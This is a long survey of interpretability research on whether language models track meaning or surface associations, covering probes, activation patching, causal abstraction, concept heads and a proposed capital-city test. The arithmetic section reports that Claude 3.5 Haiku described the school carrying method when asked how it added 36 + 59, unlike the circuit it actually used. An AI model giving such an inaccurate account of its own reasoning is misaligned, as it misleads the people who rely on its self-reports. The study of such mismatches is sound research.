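Diera and Scherp ran a more informative reversal test, swapping the two words so that the correct label changed from "more general" to "more specific" or vice versa. A probe that reads the direction of the relation should do equally well on both orders. In Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that began as "more general", and from 89% to 65% for pairs that began as "more specific". The smaller models had similar drops. The probes seem to have relied partly on clues that don't change with the order. For example, pairs like "dog" and "beagle" may tend to contain a rare word, which is still there after the swap.

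The probe's accuracy also depended on wording. With the unseen sentence "A occurs with B", accuracy averaged over Llama 3.1's layers fell from 72% to 47%. It was still 92% at the best layer, so the information was still present, but the probe no longer decoded it correctly in many layers.

The researchers also altered the features that the probe relied on most. Adding these features to activations for unrelated words made the probe detect the chosen relation in many more cases, an increase of 66 to 79 percentage points in Llama 3.1. This change in the probe's output is not surprising, because the researchers selected the features by the size of the probe's weights. They did not measure whether the model's next word changed, and they do not claim that it would.

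### Who did what to whom

Sentences that use the same words for different events are the cleanest control for vocabulary. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" have exactly the same average of static word vectors, so a probe given only that average could not distinguish them. Word order alone would still distinguish them, so a researcher also needs a sentence such as "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event as the first sentence but reverses the order of the nouns.

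Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, made 94 sets of such sentences. They studied four models, including BERT and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and compared activations at one token whose activations can depend on the whole sentence. They used the final full stop in three of the models and a special token at the start in BERT, which processes text in both directions. In all four models, the activations for the original sentence were more similar to those for the sentence with the roles reversed than to those for the passive sentence with the same meaning. The 117 people who rated the sentences judged the passive sentence to be more similar to the original.

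The result shows that role information doesn't dominate these activations, but it is weak evidence that the information is missing, partly because only the passive sentence adds words ("was" and "by"). A distinction can also be present without much effect on overall similarity, as Diera and Scherp found with antonyms.

Denning and colleagues trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences assigned the same roles (who did what to whom) or opposite ones. They used 1,200 sentences in twelve constructions, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", so that no simple rule about "by" and word order would work for all of them. They tested each classifier on two constructions left out of its training. They found limited evidence of role information anywhere in the hidden layers, but some attention heads captured the roles reliably across constructions.

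The classifier may partly explain the weak result for hidden layers. Its input was the absolute difference between two activations, unit by unit, which can obscure a feature spread over many units. The researchers also tried placing the two activations side by side, but a linear classifier is badly suited to that format because it can only add up separate contributions from each activation, and whether the two match depends on their combination.

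Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, used a similar design with brain imaging. They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, including "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For each pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities.

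Across all pairs, every kind of model had a positive correlation with the brain, which is unsurprising because most pairs differed in vocabulary. The 918 pairs that shared much of their vocabulary gave different results. The table shows correlations for these pairs, with activity in the brain's language regions and with similarity ratings from a separate group of 502 people:

| Representation | Brain activity | People's ratings |
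|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| Graph of the sentence's structure | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The transformers overestimated the similarity of sentences with swapped roles, though by less than the word averages did. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence representation the way the brain does.

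That claim is about resemblance to the brain, which is a poor guide to whether a model has the roles right. People understand these sentences, but their similarity ratings barely correlated with the brain data on these pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, higher than any representation in the table. The representation with a separate vector for each role also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. Fodor and colleagues stress that their results do not show a failure to represent roles.

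### What success and failure each establish

A probe that succeeds on new items shows that a layer's activations contain information about a property in a form the probe can read. If the probe also beats one on static vectors for the same items, the activations contain something those vectors lack, though this could still be a richer set of word associations. If the probe keeps working when the same words describe different events, and when different words describe the same event, word associations become a much less plausible explanation. The state it reads would then meet most of the definition of a meaning-tracking representation.

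Probes don't show whether the model uses the information they find. A probe is an addition to the network, and the model's own later layers may ignore that information. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged this limitation for their maps and looked at individual neurons for evidence of use.

A failed probe establishes less, because it shows only that one kind of probe, trained on one set of examples, did not find the property at one position in the network. The property may be in an attention head, at another token, or in a form that a linear formula can't extract. If the model answers questions about the property correctly over a wide range of wordings, the information must pass through its activations somewhere, so the failure reflects a limit of the probe. If the model also answers badly, and the same kind of probe easily finds the property in another model, it is reasonable to suspect that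 the first model lacks the information.

Suppose a probe reads "Canberra" from the activation at the end of "The capital of Australia is", but the model outputs "Sydney". The later layers may not have used the right answer, or they may have used it but a stronger association with Sydney outweighed it. The probe can't show which happened. To find out, a researcher would have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

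## Changing activations and tracing circuits

Probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Interventions, such as edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, test which of that information a model uses.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation removes a component's contribution. An experimenter can set the component's activation to zero, but later layers may never have received a zero there during training. Many researchers therefore replace the activation with its average over unrelated texts, which removes information specific to the prompt and keeps the activation in a normal range. If the model then stops naming Canberra, the component mattered. The result doesn't show what the component contributed, because one that only recognises questions could be as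 necessary as one that represents capitals.

In steering, the experimenter instead adds a vector to an activation, replacing a with a + αv, where v is a direction thought to represent some concept and α sets the strength. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known case, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a very long list. One feature was active when a text in any of several languages, or an image, referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

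Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to produce its output. The feature can clearly affect the output, but a setting of ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use. A feature that only raised the scores of words such as "bridge" and "orange" might also produce a fixation on the bridge. The feature's response to many descriptions and to pictures is better evidence about its content than steering is.

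In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a base prompt and pastes the saved activation into the same place. This avoids unnatural values because the model itself produced the pasted activation, although it may never have produced it together with the base prompt's other activations.

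Suppose the base prompt is "The largest city in Australia is", and the model answers "Sydney". An experimenter thinks that part of the activation at "is" represents the relation in question, such as capital or largest city, separately from the country. To test this, they copy that part from prompts about Canada. The table shows the answer that each hypothesis predicts:

| Source prompt | The state tracks the relation | The state tracks the word "capital" | The state already holds the answer |
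|---|---|---|---|
| "Canada's seat of government is" | Canberra | Sydney | Ottawa |
| "The financial capital of Canada is" | Sydney | Canberra | Toronto |

If the state tracks the relation, the first source should change the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", even though it never uses the word "capital". The second source should leave the answer as "Sydney", because Sydney is Australia's main financial centre as well as its largest city. If the model instead follows a surface rule that responds to the word "capital", only the second source should change the answer. The obvious source prompt, "The capital of Canada is", couldn't separate these hypotheses, because both predict "Canberra".

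"Sydney" in both rows would mean that the copied part had no effect, perhaps because the model represents the relation elsewhere. The experimenter would also need more wordings than these two, because a more elaborate surface rule could list both "capital" and "seat of government" and make an exception for "financial".

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often want to test a whole algorithm instead of one variable. The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. One aim is to guard against "just-so" stories that are unconnected with a model's internals.

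Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it with two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network L into states of the algorithm H. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that has a translation, the two must agree:

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

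In their example, an algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal (B₁) and whether the last two are equal (B₂), then outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are both true or both false. In a small network for this task, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs match, and otherwise exactly one is 1, so B₁ corresponds to whether the two neurons have the same value.

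For the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match and the output is "yes". For the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair doesn't match. If an experimenter copies the activations of the two neurons from the source run into the base run, the algorithm predicts "no", because B₁ is now false and B₂ is still true. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

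In large networks, a variable such as B₁ seldom corresponds to particular neurons. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activation that gives the variable its own coordinates. They swap those coordinates and then reverse the transformation. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains the map so that the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The map is usually linear, much like a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

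### When a flexible map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between algorithm and network is unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that performs the task. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. The network must also have enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

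The example with four inputs shows why. If an activation preserves the whole input, a flexible enough map can identify the input, calculate B₁ itself and put the result in the coordinate set aside for B₁. After a swap, the map's inverse can produce an activation that makes the remaining layers give the required answer, even if the network itself never computed B₁.

Sutter and colleagues trained such maps on a task with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tried to align with the models first determines the order of the names and then picks one. A flexible map aligned this algorithm perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights and could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, the most flexible map reached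 nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely, but sometimes also exceeded it.

Hewitt and Liang identified the same problem with flexible probes. An intervention shows that changing an activation affects the output, but if a map was trained to produce those effects, the algorithm may be in the map rather than in the model.

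The best reply is to test whether the map generalises, and Sutter and colleagues' own results support this. Their map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. A critic of language models therefore can't use the theorem to dismiss every intervention. But anyone who reports a match between a network and an algorithm should test the map on new words, and preferably on a random network too.

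Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the risk of a false finding but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps link causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable a researcher was looking for. In one case, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But simple rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more expressive map.

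### Copying words and copying what they mean

Some experiments avoid the problem by copying the output of whole components instead of training a map. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to separate two kinds of attention head in four models with seven to eight billion parameters. Token heads are the induction heads already described, which copy the next token from an earlier passage. Concept heads copy the content of a whole word, even if the word spans several tokens.

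To find them, the researchers used words such as "waxwing", a bird whose name one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave a model a random sequence followed by "waxwing", then repeated the sequence up to the point where the word was due. They then replaced the first half of the prompt, removing "waxwing", and ran the model on this new prompt with each head's output at that point copied in from the original run. A head that raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, had probably carried information about more than the next token. They averaged this effect over 1,024 names and other terms. For lists of random tokens, the largest effects were at most a third as large, so these heads don't simply copy several tokens at a time.

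The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token and concept heads attend to its last, by which point the model could have combined the word's tokens.

Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over random documents. They tested the models on lists of ten words followed by the same words, translations, synonyms or antonyms:

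| Task in Llama 2 | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | still works | gets worse |

With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased text that it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" to "I have caught myself many times borrowing". Llama 3 turned a Python loop into a one-line expression that builds the same list. The researchers compare this behavior to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people can grasp a written word's meaning but not its sound or spelling. One patient read "canary" as "parrot".

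The clearest evidence that concept heads carry meaning came from copying their outputs from one run to another. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama 2 was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and pasted them into a run in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they instead copied the outputs of a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, the output changed language but kept its meaning.

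The state in the concept heads therefore stays much the same across languages, changes with the word's meaning, and affects the output. This meets the working definition of a meaning-tracking representation for single words. The model may well have learned this shared state from co-occurrence, but that concerns how the state arose, not what it represents.

The result is narrower than the word "concept" suggests. It doesn't show how the model represents a sentence's meaning. The experiments identify which heads carry the word to where the model uses it, but they don't explain how the model computes the translation. The removal results were also less clear in Pythia, which was trained on far less text than the other three models, and the separation was weaker for single-token words, where token heads may also help with translation.

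### Arithmetic from partial rules

Critics have stronger evidence from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues located the components that several language models use for short arithmetic problems. Few neurons mattered, and many of those responded to a simple pattern, such as an operand or the answer lying in a certain range. Each of these neurons raised the scores of answers that fitted its pattern. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a problem, accuracy fell. They concluded that a "bag of heuristics", with no fixed order of steps, explains most of the models' accuracy on these problems.

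Anthropic researchers described a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a copy of the model in which more readable features replaced some of its parts, traced which features raised or lowered which others, and checked some of the resulting circuits by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, one route estimated the size of the sum while another produced its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate lies between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the one.

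Neither study found the general procedure that a calculator or a careful pupil follows, but the heuristics they found aren't rules about how often words occur together, either. A neuron that responds when a sum lies between 150 and 180 does so for both 80 + 85 and 149 + 12, which have no operand in common, so it tracks something about quantity. The rule for the last digit is closer to a surface rule because it works like a table indexed by digits. But the Anthropic researchers also found its features active outside problems written as sums, such as when Claude predicted the year of a journal volume, which depends on adding the volume number to the year the journal started.

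In the same study, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that change, because Dallas was still in the prompt. But the circuit also contained such a direct connection, which contributed to the original answer alongside the two-step route through Texas.

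In another test, the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The circuits for the three languages shared features for smallness and for opposites, and used separate features to choose the language of the answer. Replacing the shared feature for opposites with one for synonyms made the model give a synonym in all three languages. This agrees with Feucht's result from a different method and model.

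These circuits cover only part of what the model does. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The cases are good evidence that content-based routes exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### Replacing activations with an equation

A more demanding test is to replace a model's activations with ones built from a theory of what they contain, and see whether the model still works. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DISCOVER. It tests the theory that activations combine "fillers", such as words, with "roles", such as subject and object.

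Like the averages of word vectors discussed earlier, a sum of word vectors can't represent who did what. A tensor product representation solves this by multiplying each filler vector f by its role vector r to give a grid of numbers, f ⊗ r, before adding. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" become

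cats chase dogs: [1 0; 0 1]

dogs chase cats: [0 1; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the grid's two rows. The word vectors alone add up to (1, 1) in both cases. DISCOVER then stretches and shifts the grid to fit the network's activations, so the full equation is

activation ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The researchers train the vectors, W and b so that the equation's results match the network's activations as closely as possible. They then replace the activations with these results and run the rest of the network.

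Small networks that copied or reversed lists of letters still gave almost entirely correct answers after this replacement. The equation failed for these networks when it gave every letter the same role and so ignored order, so the method doesn't find structure everywhere. An equation without order did work for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

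The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations at every layer for the parts of the input that varied, and kept the original activations only for the fixed instructions and formatting. With roles suited to each task, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

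They also edited single parts of the original activations by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and GPT-OSS rewrote the sentence as if the economists were polite. In −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the 3 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. This second kind of edit worked 97.8% of the time, and the average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

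Sutter's objection has less force here than against distributed alignment search. The equation is fitted to match activations rather than to make interventions succeed, and its form is very restrictive. It also generalised to many combinations that the researchers withheld when fitting it, such as a particular word in the role of subject. Arithmetic was the exception among GPT-OSS's tasks.

DISCOVER also helps to interpret a weak probing result from Denning and colleagues, who found limited evidence of who did what to whom in activations at the final full stop. McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to reconstruct the preceding sentence from the activation at the full stop in seven language models. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders recovered every word in the right order, so the activation contained enough information to work out the roles. For more complex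 sentences, an equation based on word positions matched the activations much better than one based on grammatical roles. The activation at the full stop therefore seems to store mostly word order, and the roles would still have to be worked out from it.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, showed how the same equation can explain other methods. A linear probe can recover a filler from its role, and subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another has the same effect as some interchanges. In their test on simple sentences, the equation explained more than 60% of the variation in language models' activations and more than 90% in embedding models, which developers train specifically to represent whole texts. The unexplained variation in the language models may include noise, but also information that these sentences and tasks don't reveal.

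The equation explains the format of the activations, but McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how GPT-OSS produces that format or what the later layers do with it. They also chose the roles by hand for tasks with a fixed pattern.

The result is strong evidence against a mechanism that only registers which words are present. It is weaker evidence that the model uses meaning rather than sentence structure, because "subject" is a position in a sentence. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", the author is the subject but the lawyer did the saving. To show that the model tracks who does what, researchers would have to find a state for "the one who acts" that stays with the lawyer in both this sentence and its active form, "The lawyer saved the author", and then move that state to the author.

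### What single neurons do

Much of this research relies on features learned by a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. A neuron here is one number inside a layer, outside the attention heads. Researchers found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, and many concluded that networks pack several concepts into each neuron to save space. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that describing a model with its neurons takes no more active units than describing it with sparse autoencoders. Researchers can therefore trace circuits in the model itself, without using a second network.

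In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations at each step, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions therefore comes from a small share of strong activations.

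The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted these predictions for its activations, the predictions repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of substitution could repair.

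These figures show that many neurons are predictable, but not that they track meaning. "Responds to the letters iy" could accurately describe a neuron that follows a surface rule. Random text is also an easy comparison, since a neuron that responds to the word "Colorado" and one that responds to the state would both respond more to passages that mention Colorado than to random text. Tigges and colleagues mention a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending, and Colorado has tornadoes, so the neuron could be responding to spelling or to subject. Testing it on passages that describe Colorado without naming it would help show which.

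*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's informal essay accompanying the Goodfire study, describes how another neuron developed. It first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A surface rule seems to have developed into something closer to a concept, though a critic could argue that the last step only added another phrase to a list. Another neuron responds to the Titanic, and some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to occur where the next word was "boat". This looks more like predicting a word than representing a ship.

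In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the researcher to ignore it. If most neurons group related things together, then the rules that models form are less arbitrary than critics suggest. But neurons can group things by spelling, topic, next word or meaning, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between these.

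### Turning activations into words

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) summarises two other recent methods that try to express activations in ordinary language. One, a natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into a written description and then reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The quality of the reconstruction measures how much of the activation's information the description preserves, which is a stricter test than whether a label sounds right. But a description that lists the words in a passage might also allow a good reconstruction, so a high score doesn't show that the activation represents the passage's meaning.

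The second method, the Jacobian Lens, looks for patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed it, call the set of these patterns J-space and compare it to a global workspace, a term from cognitive science for a limited store of information that many mental processes can use. Much of the model's activity lies outside J-space.

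The method defines J-space by influence on later words, so it comes closer than a probe to showing what the model uses. But it doesn't show whether a pattern represents content or only an association. A pattern that makes "Sydney" more likely a few sentences later could represent a place the text is about, or it could be an association with "Australia" that hasn't yet affected the output. For now, both methods are most useful for finding states that an interchange could then test with varied wordings.

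Pierucci and colleagues raise the possibility that some internal states have no adequate description in human terms. Researchers could locate such a state, change it and measure the effects without being able to say what it represents. Part of their argument is that finite descriptions can be arranged in a list, but the possible properties of an idealised, infinite space of activations can't, so some properties have no description. This doesn't show that a trained model uses any of these properties, and Pierucci and colleagues treat that as an empirical question. If one does, the usual tests could not classify the states involved as surface rules or as meaning-tracking representations, because the experimenter has to hold a text's relevant content constant and so must know what that content is.

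### Surface rules and principles in parallel

These studies have found both kinds of mechanism, often in the same model and sometimes on the same prompt. Llama 2 copies English words through token heads and concept heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" both through Texas and through a direct link with Dallas. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this is typical of language models. They distinguish three levels of understanding:

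- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact rule that generates them.

Beckmann and Queloz's best example of the third level is "grokking", in which some small networks memorise their training examples and then, after a long period without apparent progress, abruptly begin to solve new ones. The network usually becomes simpler by some measures as this happens, which suggests that a general rule has replaced many memorised cases. But they argue that in large models, reaching a higher level doesn't remove the mechanisms below it. Memorised passages, short-sequence statistics and crude heuristics continue to operate alongside concepts and principles.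 They therefore recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task rather than which level language models as a class belong to.

Ablation can mislead an experimenter when mechanisms work in parallel. In the earlier simplified example, an association adds 2 to a city's score and the country–capital relation adds 3. For France, both add to Paris's score, so Paris leads a rival city that gets nothing from either by 5 points. Removing only the association leaves a lead of 3, and removing only the relation leaves a lead of 2. The model still answers "Paris" in both cases, so an experimenter might conclude that neither mechanism matters. This pattern appeared when Llama 2 copied English words.

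For Australia, the association favours Sydney and the relation favours Canberra, which wins by 1 point. Removing the association raises Canberra from 2.7 times to about 20 times (e³) as probable as Sydney. Removing the relation changes the answer to Sydney, which becomes about 7.4 times (e²) as probable as Canberra. The two mechanisms are as strong as before, but now removing either one has a visible effect.

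The critics' claim is not true of all model outputs if even one state that tracks content helps to produce an output. The translation experiments and the change from Texas to California are good evidence of such states. But the claim that models understand what they write isn't always true either, because some correct answers depend on shortcuts. Neither side can generalise from a circuit that supports its view, especially since researchers tend to publish the circuits they managed to interpret.

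Saying that both mechanisms exist is also incomplete without saying how much each contributes and on which prompts. The division between them may not be sharp, as the neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" suggests. A critic could still be right about a particular model and task if the association determines the answer in most cases where it and the relation disagree. The Dallas experiment can't show whether this happens, because both routes produce the answer "Austin".

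## What an interpretability test of the claim would need

A test of whether a model answers from association or from meaning needs questions for which the two lead to different answers. It also needs counts of how often each answer appeared near the question's words in the training text. Capital cities suit this test because the facts are simple and a few dozen countries probably have a city that is better known than the capital. Published studies have tried most parts of such a test, but not all of them together.

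### Four explanations to compare

The researchers would need explanations that commit to particular answers:

- *Plain association:* the model gives the city that occurs most often near the country's name.
- *Cued association:* the model gives the city that occurs most often near both the country's name and the word "capital". Without that word in the question, it falls back on plain association.
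- *Relation tracking:* the model represents which relation the question asks about and uses it to choose the city, however often the names occur together.
- *Mixed:* the model represents the relation for every country, but frequency decides how strongly that state affects the answer.

The test includes a cued version of the association hypothesis because the plain version is too easy to refute. Completing "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" is enough to refute the plain version, but a critic can reply that the word "capital" triggered the answer.

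One equation can express all four. Let D be the capital's raw score minus the score of its better-known rival:

D = g·R − β ln(n_rival / n_capital).

Each n is the number of training passages that mention the country with one of the two cities. R is the support that the relation could give the capital, g is the share of that support that reaches the output, and β is the strength of association. In both association rules, g is 0, and the cued rule's n's include only passages that contain "capital". In relation tracking, β is 0 and g is 1 for every country. In the mixed explanation, g rises with n_capital.

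Suppose R is 3, β is 1, and the rival appears three times as often as the capital (all invented numbers). If g is 0.9 for a much-discussed country, D is 1.6 and the capital is about five times as probable as its rival. If g is 0.3 for a rarely discussed country, D is −0.2 and the rival is slightly more probable.

One study already gives some reason to take the mixed explanation seriously. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They combined 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia models gave the true capital more often when the country appeared often in their training text, and repeated the false capital less often when that city appeared often.

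In Pythia 1.4B, Yu and colleagues also found one attention head that promoted the memorised answer. When they multiplied its contribution by −0.7, the model gave the false city 88% of the time and the true one 4%. However, these experiments test whether the model answers from memory or from a statement in the prompt. They don't show whether the memorised "Warsaw" comes from association or from the relation, which a test of the critics' claim would have to do.

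### Counting the training text

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search index that counts exact strings in trillions of tokens, usually within milliseconds. Public indexes cover the main pretraining text of the Pythia and OLMo 2 models, so a first study could use either family. Researchers could then repeat the study on the newer, fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters described in *Olmo 3* (2025).

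For each country, they would count the passages that mention it with each of its main cities, and how many of those also contain "capital". They would also look up what follows the exact wording of every test question. The counts for Australia might look like this (invented numbers):

| Passages containing | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Australia" | 900,000 | 700,000 | 300,000 |
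| "Australia" and "capital" | 60,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |

With these counts, plain association gives Sydney and cued association gives Canberra.

Such counts have known errors. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that an exact count is a minimum, because it misses passages that differ only in a quotation mark or line break. The OLMo 2 index also leaves out a short final stage of pretraining, and a failed query can look like a count of zero. According to *Counting Clues* (2025), the index treats capitalised and lower-case forms as different tokens and finds pairs of terms only within 1,000 tokens of each other. It also returns estimates when a term occurs more than 500,000 times, as "Australia" surely does. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) avoids the token problem by indexing the raw text.

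The researchers could get exact pair counts with a program from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which found the frequency thresholds for linear maps. The program counts pairs within the same stretches of text that the model received in training. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors.

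A test should record both raw co-occurrence and the share of an entity's mentions that include the answer. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models were also more accurate when this share was larger. Two capitals could appear with their countries equally often and still differ in this share.

The researchers should use the counts to decide which countries qualify. Canada, Turkey, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan are likely candidates. South Africa and Bolivia are poor ones because they divide the functions of a capital between cities. The United States is also a poor candidate because "Washington" is a state and a surname too. If 30 countries remain and the model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Adding the 33 US states whose capital isn't their largest city could reduce the margin to about 10 points.

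### Questions on which the explanations disagree

The questions should vary wording and content separately. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) includes 19 ways to ask for a country's capital, but 18 of them contain the word "capital", so a model could answer almost all of them by cued association. The test also needs questions without that word, such as "The Australian parliament meets in" and "Most foreign ambassadors to Australia work in". A critic could add "parliament" and "ambassadors" to the list of cues, but would have to do this before seeing the results.

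Correct answers are harder to attribute to cued association when the question keeps the cue but changes the relation. For example, "The capital of Australia's most populous state is" should lead to Sydney, the capital of New South Wales, while cued association would give Canberra. A model might fail this question simply because it can't combine two facts, so the researchers should also ask for each fact separately. They could also ask where the Dutch government sits, which is The Hague rather than the capital, Amsterdam, or where Australia's parliament met in 1920, which was Melbourne.

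A model that answers "Sydney" to the ordinary question may not be relying on association, either. Sydney is also Australia's largest city, so the model could represent a relation correctly but choose the wrong one. Merullo and colleagues found that "country's largest city" is among the relations that one linear map handles best. Brazil may help distinguish the two mistakes if the counts show that Rio de Janeiro appears with the country most often. Rio would then be the associated city, São Paulo the largest and Brasília the capital, so the two mistakes would produce different names.

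The researchers would compare the model's probabilities for a fixed set of cities, which must include tempting wrong answers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested its models on 500 facts, with five options per question. For capitals, the wrong options included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. One model was right 32.4% of the time with wrong options like these and 42.4% of the time with wrong options drawn at random.

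The test would also need to compare the language model's answers with those of systems that have only word statistics. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) built two such systems from OLMo 2's own training text, one from short word sequences and one from co-occurrences. OLMo 2's predictions were closer to theirs than to a random baseline. A full set of baselines would also include static word embeddings and a network with random weights. Each baseline should be judged by how well it predicts the model's actual answers, including its mistakes, because the dispute is about how the model works rather than which system answers geography questions more accurately.

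### Exchanging activations

Next, the researchers would look for the state that represents the relation. They would choose the layer and coordinates using some of the countries, then run every exchange on the others. The basic exchange copies this state from "Canada's seat of government is" into "The largest city in Australia is". If the model tracks the relation, the answer should change to Canberra. They should repeat the search on a network with random weights, since a flexible enough method can find a working "state" even there.

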